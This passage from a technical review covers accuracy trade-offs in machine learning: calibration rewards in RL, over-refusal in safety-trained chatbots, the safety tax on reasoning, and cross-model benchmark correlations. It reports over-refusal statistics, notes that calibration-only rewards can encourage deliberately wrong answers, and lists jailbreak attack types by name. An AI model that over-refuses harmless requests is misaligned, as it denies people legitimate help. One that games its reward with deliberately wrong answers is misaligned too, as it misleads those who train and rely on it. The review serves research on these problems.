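Fine-tuning can improve calibration as well as harm it. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images, including two sizes of LLaVA-v1.5, before and after fine-tuning. Calibration worsened on some datasets but improved on more.

### Adding calibration to the reward

Many recent models learn to reason by reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and it gets a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, regardless of its confidence.

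Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the model to state a confidence $q$ as well and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score. With $c=1$ for a correct answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The penalty uses the version of the Brier score for a single answer with a single confidence. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

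$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]$$

The bracket is smallest when $q=p$, where it equals $p(1-p)$ and the expected reward is $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 on average at a stated confidence of 60%, but only 0.20 at 100%. An answer with a 30% chance earns at most 0.09 on average.

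The right-or-wrong part of the reward is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct loses at least 0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence loses nothing. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration can encourage deliberately wrong answers, particularly in larger models.

The log loss fails even with the right-or-wrong reward included, because the answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn at most $0.60-0.67=-0.07$, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that any proper scoring rule with a limited penalty works if correctness has enough weight. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) derives conditions for a broader class of rewards.

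Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that some doubt was justified. They trained other copies of the model on 15,000 maths problems. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), first on the kind of task used in training and then averaged over other kinds.

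| Training data | Reward | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
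| Maths | With Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but the table supports this only for tasks not used in training. On the training tasks, the right-or-wrong reward reduced calibration error.

This is probably because the model became almost certain of all its answers. After right-or-wrong training on HotpotQA, its calibration error equals its share of wrong answers, both on HotpotQA (0.37) and on the other tasks (0.46). A model that always states 100% confidence would produce the same numbers. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 23 points, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. On the other tasks, accuracy barely moved, so the extra confidence widened the gap.

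*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence while training it with a right-or-wrong reward. As the model's reasoning accuracy improved, its average confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

The Brier penalty removed nearly all the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On the other tasks, the calibration error was still large, at 0.21. After training on HotpotQA, accuracy on those tasks was 2.3 points higher than with the right-or-wrong reward, but after training on maths it was 1.6 points lower. The researchers also tried fine-tuning the model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty first. After maths training, this version had the lowest calibration error on other tasks, 0.18, but its accuracy fell to 43.8%, below that of the untrained model. They suspect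 that the fine-tuning made the model lose some of its earlier knowledge.

The proof shows that the best achievable behaviour under this reward is both accurate and calibrated, but not that training will reach it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that existing methods of improving calibration lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B.

Damani and colleagues also tried a method that, like temperature scaling, leaves the answers unchanged. They trained a second model to estimate whether each answer from the right-or-wrong model was correct. Accuracy stayed at 63.0% and calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.07, but the error was 0.24 on other tasks. The user also has to run two large models. Simply prompting the right-or-wrong model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the HotpotQA error only to 0.34.

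These results fit an *omitted-objective trade-off*. Training damages calibration because the reward doesn't include it, and a developer can repair most of the damage by changing the reward.

### Refusal and the shared threshold

Safety training teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, but the chatbot may also start refusing harmless ones that look similar, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process. This problem, called over-refusal, is harder to fix by changing the reward than poor calibration is, because a model can change its stated confidence without changing its answer, but it has to either answer a request or refuse it.

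Suppose a chatbot gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones. The developer sets the threshold to refuse a chosen share of harmful requests.

| Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused, shift of 2 | Harmless requests refused, shift of 3 |
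|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 2% |
| 90% | 24% | 4% |
| 95% | 36% | 9% |

Moving down a column lowers the threshold, which always increases both kinds of refusal. No reward can remove this *shared-threshold trade-off* while the scores overlap. A developer can reduce it only by teaching the model to tell the requests apart better, which corresponds to moving from the middle column to the right-hand column.

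Real models show a similar pattern during training. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with safe refusals. As training went on, the two larger models came to reject more than 90% of toxic prompts, and the smallest more than 75%. The rejection rate for harmless prompts that looked toxic rose too, passing 20%. Across 72 published models, however, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found almost no correlation between violations and over-refusal.

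To explain the joint rise, Lu and colleagues estimated how much a training step on one prompt changes the model's response to another. The effect depends on how similar the two prompts' gradients are, that is, whether training on each would adjust the weights in the same direction. In samples of 25 prompts of each type, the gradients of toxic and seemingly toxic prompts stayed highly similar throughout training, so teaching the model to refuse toxic prompts also taught it to refuse seemingly toxic ones.

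*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which tested five models that understand Arabic on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts written by people. Models trained only on refusals soon refused almost everything. Three refused more than 80% of harmless prompts by the tenth training step, and the other two did by the thirtieth. The models collapsed because the training left out an objective, as nothing in refusal-only data rewards a helpful answer.

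The researchers then mixed in helpful answers in various proportions. For each model, they picked the version that refused the fewest harmless prompts while still refusing about 90% of harmful ones.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before → after | Harmless prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 86.2% → 92.3% | 19.4% → 16.5% |
| Fanar 9B | 74.7% → 90.0% | 28.8% → 14.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79.6% → 92.8% | 10.6% → 22.0% |
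| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.1% → 92.8% | 9.5% → 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% → 92.4% | 8.3% → 18.6% |

ALLaM and Fanar improved on both measures, so they must have started below their frontiers. The other three refused more prompts of every kind, as if the developer had lowered the threshold for refusing. Further training with DPO partly reversed this shift in Qwen2.5 7B, to 89.5% and 13.7%, but increased it in Llama, to 96.2% and 31.3%.

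Raising the target refusal rate for harmful prompts from 90% to 95% increased wrongful refusals by 7.8 to 23.4 percentage points in the four models that could reach 95%. In the invented example with a shift of 2, the same change adds about 12 points.

Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts do not rise together at every stage of a training run. On one mixture, ALLaM's wrongful refusals fell from 39.9% to 19.5% between checkpoints 50 and 200, while it still refused more than 92% of harmful prompts. It had learned to refuse before it learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

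These rates depend on an automatic judge, which matched the human verdict on 88.7% of 300 audited responses. A response that doesn't refuse may still be safe. Of the 44 audited responses that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt, people rated 25 as harmful. Most of the others were confused, mixed a refusal with other content, or steered the user towards something safe.

Several methods try to make models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones instead of moving the threshold for refusal. Lu and colleagues first trained models to represent toxic and seemingly toxic prompts differently, then gave them safety training. They report that this reduced over-refusal and preserved the safety gains. But the 250 seemingly toxic prompts they used came from XSTest, which is also one of their five tests of over-refusal, so the other four are better evidence.

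The wording of the refusals also matters. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each training refusal into a stock statement, such as an apology, and the reason for refusing. Models trained on the reasons alone made fewer false refusals and were about as safe. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock statements encourage models to rely on superficial cues. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace over-refusal to harmless phrases in harmful training requests, which models learn to treat as cues for refusing.

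### The safety tax on reasoning

Safety training can also make a model worse at problems unrelated to safety. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied s1.1-32B, a general assistant that other researchers had trained to reason at length. They fine-tuned it for five passes on 1,000 safety examples of one of two types. SafeChain examples contain long reasoning about the request, while DirectRefusal examples contain a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. They measured reasoning by the average score on three tests, and harmfulness by the share of harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

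| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model with a lower average reasoning score than it had before learning to reason. That average gives a 30-question maths competition the same weight as much longer tests, and the model's drop from 40% to 13.3% on the competition amounts to eight questions. Its drop from 91.6% to 48.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, is more reliable evidence of the loss.

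Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models, using only GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After training on SafeChain, a DeepSeek model lost only one point, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model, and the researchers suggest that training on familiar data harms reasoning less. LIMO-32B lost eight points after the same training, but its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so it did not trade reasoning ability for safety.

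Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second. Their comparison does not separate the effect of learning to refuse from that of the training format. DirectRefusal trains the model to produce short, fixed thoughts and includes no maths problems, so the model may stop reasoning at length regardless of what the examples are about. Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short thoughts would test this.

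The definition in *SAVeR²* (2026) has the same ambiguity. If $\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)$ is the reasoning performance before safety training and $\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)$ the performance afterwards, the change is

$$\Delta_r=\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)-\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)$$

Any negative value counts as a safety tax, whether it comes from refusing, from shorter reasoning or from forgetting.

If the trade-off arises mainly because training omits an objective, better training data should reduce it, and some evidence suggests that it does. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model writes its own safety examples, which keeps them close to its usual way of reasoning. On Qwen3-0.6B, this made the model safer than a reinforcement-learning method did, with comparable reasoning. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that adding just 100 harmless examples to the safety data greatly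 reduced over-refusal, while attacks still succeeded only 4.0% to 7.3% of the time.

Training can still reduce a property that the objective rewards. TRADES rewards both clean accuracy and robustness, yet ResNet-18 lost almost ten points of clean accuracy as the weight on robustness rose. On the safety tax, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the methods tried so far reduce the loss of general ability, but a slight loss remains.

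## Comparisons across published models

A hospital that wants an image classifier, or a company that wants a chatbot, usually picks from models that other organisations have already trained. The buyer can see how the finished models rank, but not how much accuracy each developer gave up for robustness. Researchers have reported correlations between such rankings from almost +1 to about −0.8, and the sign depends on how they measured each property and which models they included.

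### Scoring general ability

Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. If they don't, a developer can train a larger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety, a practice the team calls safetywashing.

They ran 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, among them MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems. The results form a matrix with one row per model and one column per test. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counts for more just because its scores are more spread out. Then they found the first principal component, the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most. With $B$ for the rescaled matrix and $PC_1$ for the weights, the score of model $i$ is

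$$\text{capabilities score}_i=(B\cdot PC_1)_i$$

With only two tests and equal weights, each weight would be $1/\sqrt2\approx 0.71$. A model one standard deviation above average on both tests would score 1.41, and a model above average on one and equally far below on the other would score 0.

This single score accounts for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on the rest. The score ranges from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. For image classifiers, Ren and colleagues used clean accuracy on ImageNet instead of a combined score.

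They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and computed Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, $n$ models with rank differences $d_i$ give

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If five models, listed from most to least able, rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety, the squared differences between the two rankings sum to 4 and the rank correlation is $1-24/120=0.8$. Ren and colleagues would write this as 80%. For comparison, they note that tests of general ability correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, and they treat anything below 40% as low.

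Ranks don't reflect how far apart the scores are, so a benchmark on which all models do almost equally well can still show a strong correlation. The sample is also small. If the 26 models were independent, an observed correlation of 20% would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly −20% to +55%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since eight of the 26 are different sizes of Qwen-1.5.

### Why the Brier score tracks accuracy

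For calibration, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on the same dataset in place of the capabilities score. The correlations depend heavily on the measure, and a positive one means that more accurate models do better on it. Among chat models answering MMLU questions, accuracy correlates at 95.5% with the Brier score but at only 20.1% with root mean square (RMS) calibration error. Among image classifiers on ImageNet, the figures are 98.5% and 15.2%.

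The difference comes from the part of the Brier score that has nothing to do with calibration. Take the version for a single answer with a single stated confidence. Of the answers given at confidence $c$, suppose a share $a$ are right. Each right answer adds $(1-c)^2$ to the score and each wrong one adds $c^2$, so the average is

$$a(1-c)^2+(1-a)c^2=(c-a)^2+a(1-a)$$

Averaging over all confidence levels gives

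$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(c-a)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[a(1-a)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The refinement term is small when the share of right answers at each confidence level is close to 0% or 100%. A model that is right 95% of the time therefore has a small refinement term, however accurate its confidence estimates are.

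The refinement term is usually much larger than the calibration term. In the earlier example of 100 answers, half at 90% confidence and half at 60%, the calibration term is 0.005 and the refinement term is 0.2, so the calibration term makes up about 2% of the score.

The Brier score can even improve from model to model while calibration gets worse, as in these three invented models, each of which assigns the same confidence to all its answers.

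| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% | 0.0025 | 0.2500 | 0.2525 |
| B | 65% | 75% | 0.0100 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| C | 80% | 95% | 0.0225 | 0.1600 | 0.1825 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 5 points to 15, yet model C has the best Brier score. Accuracy and calibration rise together perfectly when calibration is measured by the Brier score, but trade off perfectly when it is measured by RMS calibration error.

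Within one model, the Brier score can improve through better calibration alone. If an engineer uses temperature scaling to lower model C's confidence from 95% to 80%, its answers stay the same, but its Brier score improves from 0.1825 to 0.16. Ren and colleagues point out that the score can isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model, but that across models it mostly reflects accuracy.

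At low accuracy, the single-confidence formula can give a less accurate model a better score. A calibrated model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time and scores 0.1875, better than the 0.25 of a calibrated model that is right half the time. Ren's team measured a version that covers the probabilities of all the options and avoids this problem. The guesser still scores 0.1875, but a calibrated model that puts 50% on its chosen option and spreads the rest evenly scores 0.167. This helps explain why the correlation stays so high on MMLU, a four-option test on which the weakest models may do little better than guessing.

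The weak correlation for RMS calibration error is less stable than it appears from the headline figures. Ren and colleagues also tested the chat models on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical situations, and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Dataset | Brier score | RMS calibration error | RMS calibration error after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 95.5% | 20.1% | −8.2% |
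| PIQA | 99.2% | 47.9% | −7.0% |
| MedQA | 83.4% | 38.6% | 31.0% |

They describe their results as similar across datasets and after temperature scaling. That is fair for the Brier score, but on PIQA the correlation with RMS calibration error is above their own 40% threshold, and temperature scaling removes it. Uniform overconfidence could explain this pattern. If every model stated 95% confidence on every question, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be 95% minus accuracy, so more accurate models would also be better calibrated. Fitting a temperature to each model would close the gap for all of them, leaving little variation to correlate. Something else must explain the correlation on MedQA, where scaling barely changes it.

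The study also shows how a comparison across models can miss the effect of training. The chat models' RMS calibration error was on average 11.5% higher than the base models', much as OpenAI had found for GPT-4, but its correlation with accuracy hardly changed. Post-training seems to have worsened calibration across the whole collection, but someone who looked only at the chat models would just see accuracy and calibration rising weakly together.

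### Robustness measures that disagree

Ren and colleagues found that the relationship between general ability and robustness varied by test. The table gives the correlation for each test. For jailbreaks, the robustness score is the share of attacks that failed.

| Test | What it contains | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
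| ANLI | Reasoning questions chosen because earlier language models got them wrong | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Language tasks with stronger word changes | 45.8% |
| GCG | Harmful requests with a suffix found by gradient search | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests inside templates that people wrote | −31.4% |
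| PGD on ImageNet | Small pixel changes found by gradient search | −41.8% |
| TAP | Harmful requests that another language model rewrote | −42.8% |

The tests with high positive correlations measure whether models answer difficult inputs correctly, which more able models do more often. AdvGLUE's alterations add little to the correlation with ability, since scores on its unaltered tasks already correlate with ability at 61.7%.

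A jailbreak is an input meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request. A model does not need to be good at mathematics to refuse, and a lack of ability can even help it resist. Among base models, which have had no training to refuse, the correlations between capability and resistance are close to −79% for human jailbreaks and TAP. For plain harmful requests, the correlation is −65.5% among base models and −18.2% among chat models. An attack on a weak base model may fail because the model cannot write a usable answer.

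The two ImageNet results bear most directly on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. ImageNet-A gives a correlation of 97.9% and PGD gives −41.8%. Ren's team suggests that fixed collections of difficult images are more likely than adaptive attacks to measure general ability. But the two tests also used different networks. For ImageNet-A, the appendix lists 63 networks that had no adversarial training, from the small MobileNet to the huge version of ConvNeXt-V2, some of them pretrained on a much larger image collection. For PGD, nearly every network listed had adversarial training. The change of sign could therefore come from the test, the networks or both.

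### The networks behind the −41.8%

Ren and colleagues list 64 networks in the attack pool in their appendix but report 63 adversarially trained ones in the main text. The extra one may be the single ResNet50 listed without a training budget. The following counts group the listed networks by architecture and type of training budget.

| Architecture | No budget listed | Budgets on Euclidean length | Budgets per pixel | Total |
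|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 15 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| ResNet18 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| WideResNet-50-4 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Six other convolutional networks | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Six newer networks (ViT, Swin, ConvNeXt) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Four architectures account for 52 of the 64 networks. Each appears at nine limits on Euclidean length, from 0.01 to 5, and three also appear at five per-pixel limits, from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The appendix credits these networks to Salman and colleagues, whose experiments deliberately varied $\varepsilon$.

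Much of the variation in the pool therefore probably comes from differences in $\varepsilon$ within an architecture. In the three architectures from Salman's study described earlier, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 3 lowered clean accuracy by 15 to 20 points, while the best and worst of the three differed by 13 points after ordinary training. A pool with so many settings and so few architectures can give a negative correlation even if larger networks are better on both measures, for the same reason that doubling the range of $\varepsilon$ reversed the sign for the nine invented models. This explanation is an inference from the model list, since Ren and colleagues report one correlation for the pool and no separate figures for each architecture.

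The strength of the test attack probably matters too. Only three of the 64 networks were trained against changes as large as the 8/255 per pixel used in the test. A change of that size to every value in a 224-by-224 colour image has a Euclidean length of about 12, whereas the largest Euclidean limit used in training was 5. Twenty-five networks were trained without attacks or with a Euclidean limit of at most 0.5. They probably fail on nearly every attacked image but keep most of their clean accuracy, while networks trained with large limits resist more attacks and have lower clean accuracy. That difference alone would make the correlation negative.

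If only $\varepsilon$ varied, the correlation would probably be much closer to −100%. The observed correlation may be weaker partly because the wider networks and newer designs do better than ResNet18 on both measures. Differences among networks that fail almost every time could also weaken it, because they are mostly noise but a rank correlation gives them as much weight as differences among robust networks.

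Ren and colleagues use the figure to argue that resistance to gradient attacks is distinct from general ability. The pool of models partly supports this, because an engineer can raise robust accuracy without raising clean accuracy. But it is weak evidence that the more accurate of two independently developed networks will be less robust.

### A leaderboard with one budget per track

RobustBench comes closer to that comparison. It tests all the networks on a given track with the same attack at the same budget, so developers who want a high ranking have good reason to train for that budget. The entries differ mainly in architecture, data and training method.

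Bunzel reports the average clean accuracy for each track and for the ten most robust networks in it. Removing those ten from the track average gives the average for the other networks.

| Track | Ten most robust | All others | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 93.65% | 86.79% (88 networks) | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 93.80% | 89.78% (10 networks) | 4.0 |
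| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 74.87% | 63.66% (28 networks) | 11.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 77.94% | 70.71% (20 networks) | 7.2 |

On every RobustBench track, the most robust networks are also more accurate on unaltered images. On ImageNet, this is the opposite of what one would expect from the attack pool of Ren and colleagues. However, RobustBench also uses a smaller budget and a stronger combination of attacks, so the two comparisons differ in more than their mix of networks.

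These averages suggest a positive correlation but don't establish one. Bunzel reports no coefficient, and clean and robust accuracy could still be negatively related within either group. Bunzel's figures also imply that one CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of only 44.7%, less than half that of the best networks, and a single point that far from the others can shift an ordinary correlation considerably.

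Among the top models, clean accuracy and robustness trade off. The most robust CIFAR-10 network, the very large MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the highest clean accuracy on the track, at 95.23%, but is less robust.

Progress over time probably explains much of the positive pattern. Later entries could use newer architectures, more data and better training methods, which can raise both clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the entries from 2023 have the highest average clean accuracy of any year, 93.16%. This is consistent with the losses Bunzel found when comparing each robust network with an ordinary one of the same architecture, because a newer network can lose eight points of clean accuracy to adversarial training and still score higher than an older robust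 network.

Accuracy and robustness can also be negatively correlated across networks that do not differ in $\varepsilon$. Su and colleagues found in 2018 that, among standard networks without adversarial training, the more accurate ones were less robust. Excluding adversarially trained networks from a comparison therefore does not guarantee that accuracy and robustness rise together.

### Model size and attack success

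*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 published vision models by size. The models have between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, and their training sets contain between 1.2 million and 22 billion images.

The attacks randomly shift an image's hue, saturation, contrast or brightness, overlay it with semi-transparent geometric patterns like those in CAPTCHA puzzles, or manipulate it with other objects. They do not use the model's gradients and have no perturbation budget. The remaining tests are existing collections of corrupted images and of objects in unusual styles, such as artistic renditions. People can usually still recognise the object. In a small check with six people, average accuracy stayed above 93% even under the most severe geometric pattern.

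The researchers measured the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of images that the model first classified correctly and then got wrong after the alteration. They averaged it over six categories of attack and fitted a line to the 36 models, with $N$ for the number of parameters:

$$\text{ASR}=141.18-13.39\,\log_{10}N$$

The ASR falls by about 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in model size. The line gives an ASR of 42% for a model with 25.6 million parameters, the size of ResNet50, and 29% for one ten times as large. The ASR counts only images that the model classified correctly before they were altered, so higher clean accuracy does not by itself lower the ASR. If a larger model also has higher clean accuracy, both that and its lower ASR raise its accuracy on altered images.

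Larger models usually have larger training sets, with a correlation of 0.59 across the 36 models. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a line to data alone, a tenfold increase in training images was associated with a 3.2-point fall in the ASR. The effect of data shrank to 0.5 points when they fitted size and data together, while the effect of size stayed at 12.5 points. Most of the apparent benefit of data therefore arose because the models trained on more data were also larger.

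Size still leaves much of the difference in robustness unexplained. The largest version of DINOv2, a model that learns from unlabelled images, has an ASR of 10.3%, about half of what the fitted line predicts for its 1.14 billion parameters. It learned from 142 million carefully selected images. Two SigLIP models of roughly the same size almost match its ASR, but they trained on about 155 times as much data. Among several versions of CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions, the researchers found that the same architecture was almost always more robust when trained on more data. This benefit is easy to miss in the fit across all 36 models.

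A company that trains a billion-parameter model probably also selects its data more carefully and tunes the training for longer, so part of the 13.4 points may come from those differences. The DINOv2 family gives a cleaner comparison because its four sizes share one dataset, and the larger versions were more robust there too.

The slope does not extend to PGD or the RobustBench tracks. Those attacks search for each network's own weak points, whereas most of these alterations are the same for every network or chosen at random. In that respect the alterations resemble ImageNet-A, on which robustness also rises with general ability. Zimmerli's team lists gradient-based attacks as future work.

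### Refusal across chat models

Negative correlations across models also occur outside image classification. Ren and colleagues found that more able chat models were more sycophantic, in that they more often repeated the answer the user seemed to prefer. On a scale where higher scores mean less sycophancy, the correlation with ability was −66.8%. A much larger study found an equally strong trade-off between two safety properties.

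Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They used a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams, which takes into account that some questions are harder than others and that some distinguish better between strong and weak candidates. The probability that model $m$ passes item $j$ is

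$$P(x_{mj}=1)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m-b_j)\big)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability on the benchmark, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If an item's discrimination is 2, a model one unit above the item's difficulty passes 88% of the time and a model one unit below passes 12%.

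"Ability" here means a tendency to do what the benchmark rewards. On HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, a model passes by refusing a harmful request. On OR-Bench-Hard, it passes by answering a harmless request that looks harmful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each benchmark and correlated the estimates across the 134 models with a valid score on every item.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so models that refuse the harmful requests in one usually refuse those in the other. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77), so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to answer fewer harmless ones.

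The shared-threshold trade-off would produce this pattern if developers differed more in where they set the threshold than in how well their models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In the acquisition-allocation model, this would mean that allocation varies more than acquisition. OR-Bench-Hard also consists of the harmless requests that are easiest to mistake for harmful ones, so the trade-off should be weaker for everyday questions.

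The 134 models are far from independent. Seven developers supplied 122 of the original 192, and Alibaba's Qwen family supplied 36, many of them closely related versions. The negative sign of the correlation is still probably not due to chance in sampling, because even if the 134 models carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.67 would run from about −0.86 to −0.32.

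The cause of the trade-off is harder to identify. It may arise because some developers train all their models to refuse readily while others train theirs to comply, or it may appear among models from the same developer. In the first case, comparing two models from one developer might show no trade-off. The correlation is not reported separately for each developer. The near-zero correlation in the benchmark of robotic health attendants shows that the result depends on the prompts and the models.

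*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) raises a different doubt, about what HarmBench measures. A single tendency to refuse could not account for the results of the 81 models analysed. Three separate abilities predicted unseen responses better: one for direct harmful requests, one for requests inside a longer scenario, and one for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Ability on the copyright items correlated at only 0.45 with ability on the direct requests, probably because reproducing a text depends on whether the model memorised it.

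This doubt weakens the evidence for the negative correlation only somewhat. Fonseca Rivera's team may have left out the copyright items, since they used 296 HarmBench items and Stewart's data has 298 without them. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, a model with two abilities still predicted responses better than one with a single ability, but by a smaller margin. The correlation is also negative on SORRY-Bench, a separate set of harmful requests.

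No single safety score can summarize all eight benchmarks. One factor explains 47% of the variation among the models, and three explain 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues label these three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". Refusal strictness has almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but correlates positively with contextual harm (0.65). They consider it well established that there are at least two factors, but are less certain about the third.

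Averaging benchmark scores can reward the wrong behaviour. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusal while OR-Bench-Hard penalises it, so the correlations among the three average −0.18. A chatbot that refused every request would score 100% on the first two and zero on the third, for an average of 67%.

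## Studies that vary size and training together

The effects of size and training are mixed together in published models. A laboratory can separate them by training every size at every setting, as in the invented example with three sizes and three budgets. Real studies usually cover only some of these combinations.

### A Simpson's paradox in a deep learning contest

The most direct documented case is about test accuracy and network weights, not robustness. The organisers of a 2020 contest released about 150 trained image classifiers and asked entrants to predict how well each would do on new images. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) later studied these networks and found Simpson's paradox in one of the contest's two tasks.

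The networks in each group had the same number of layers but different optimiser and regularisation settings: batch size (the number of images per weight update), weight decay, and dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units during training.

Martin and Mahoney wanted to judge a network from its weights, without any test images. One of their measures, LogSpectralNorm, describes scale. It averages over the layers the logarithm of the most that each layer can stretch its input. The other, Alpha, describes shape. Each layer's weight matrix $W$ gives a set of eigenvalues $\lambda$, those of $W^TW$, and in well-trained networks their density falls off roughly as

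$$\rho(\lambda)\sim\lambda^{-\alpha}$$

Alpha is the average exponent over the layers. A small alpha means a few eigenvalues are very large, which the theory behind the measure links to stronger correlations learned from the data. Theorists expect better networks to have smaller values of both measures.

The table gives Kendall's rank correlation with test accuracy for the networks trained on SVHN house numbers. It is the share of pairs of networks that fall in the same order on both quantities, minus the share that fall in opposite orders.

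| Networks | Alpha and test accuracy | LogSpectralNorm and test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 layers | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| 10 layers, one batch size | −0.87 | 0.47 |
| 10 layers, three batch sizes | −0.67 | 0.60 |
| 13 layers | −0.74 | 0.01 |
| All groups combined | Rising trend | Falling trend |

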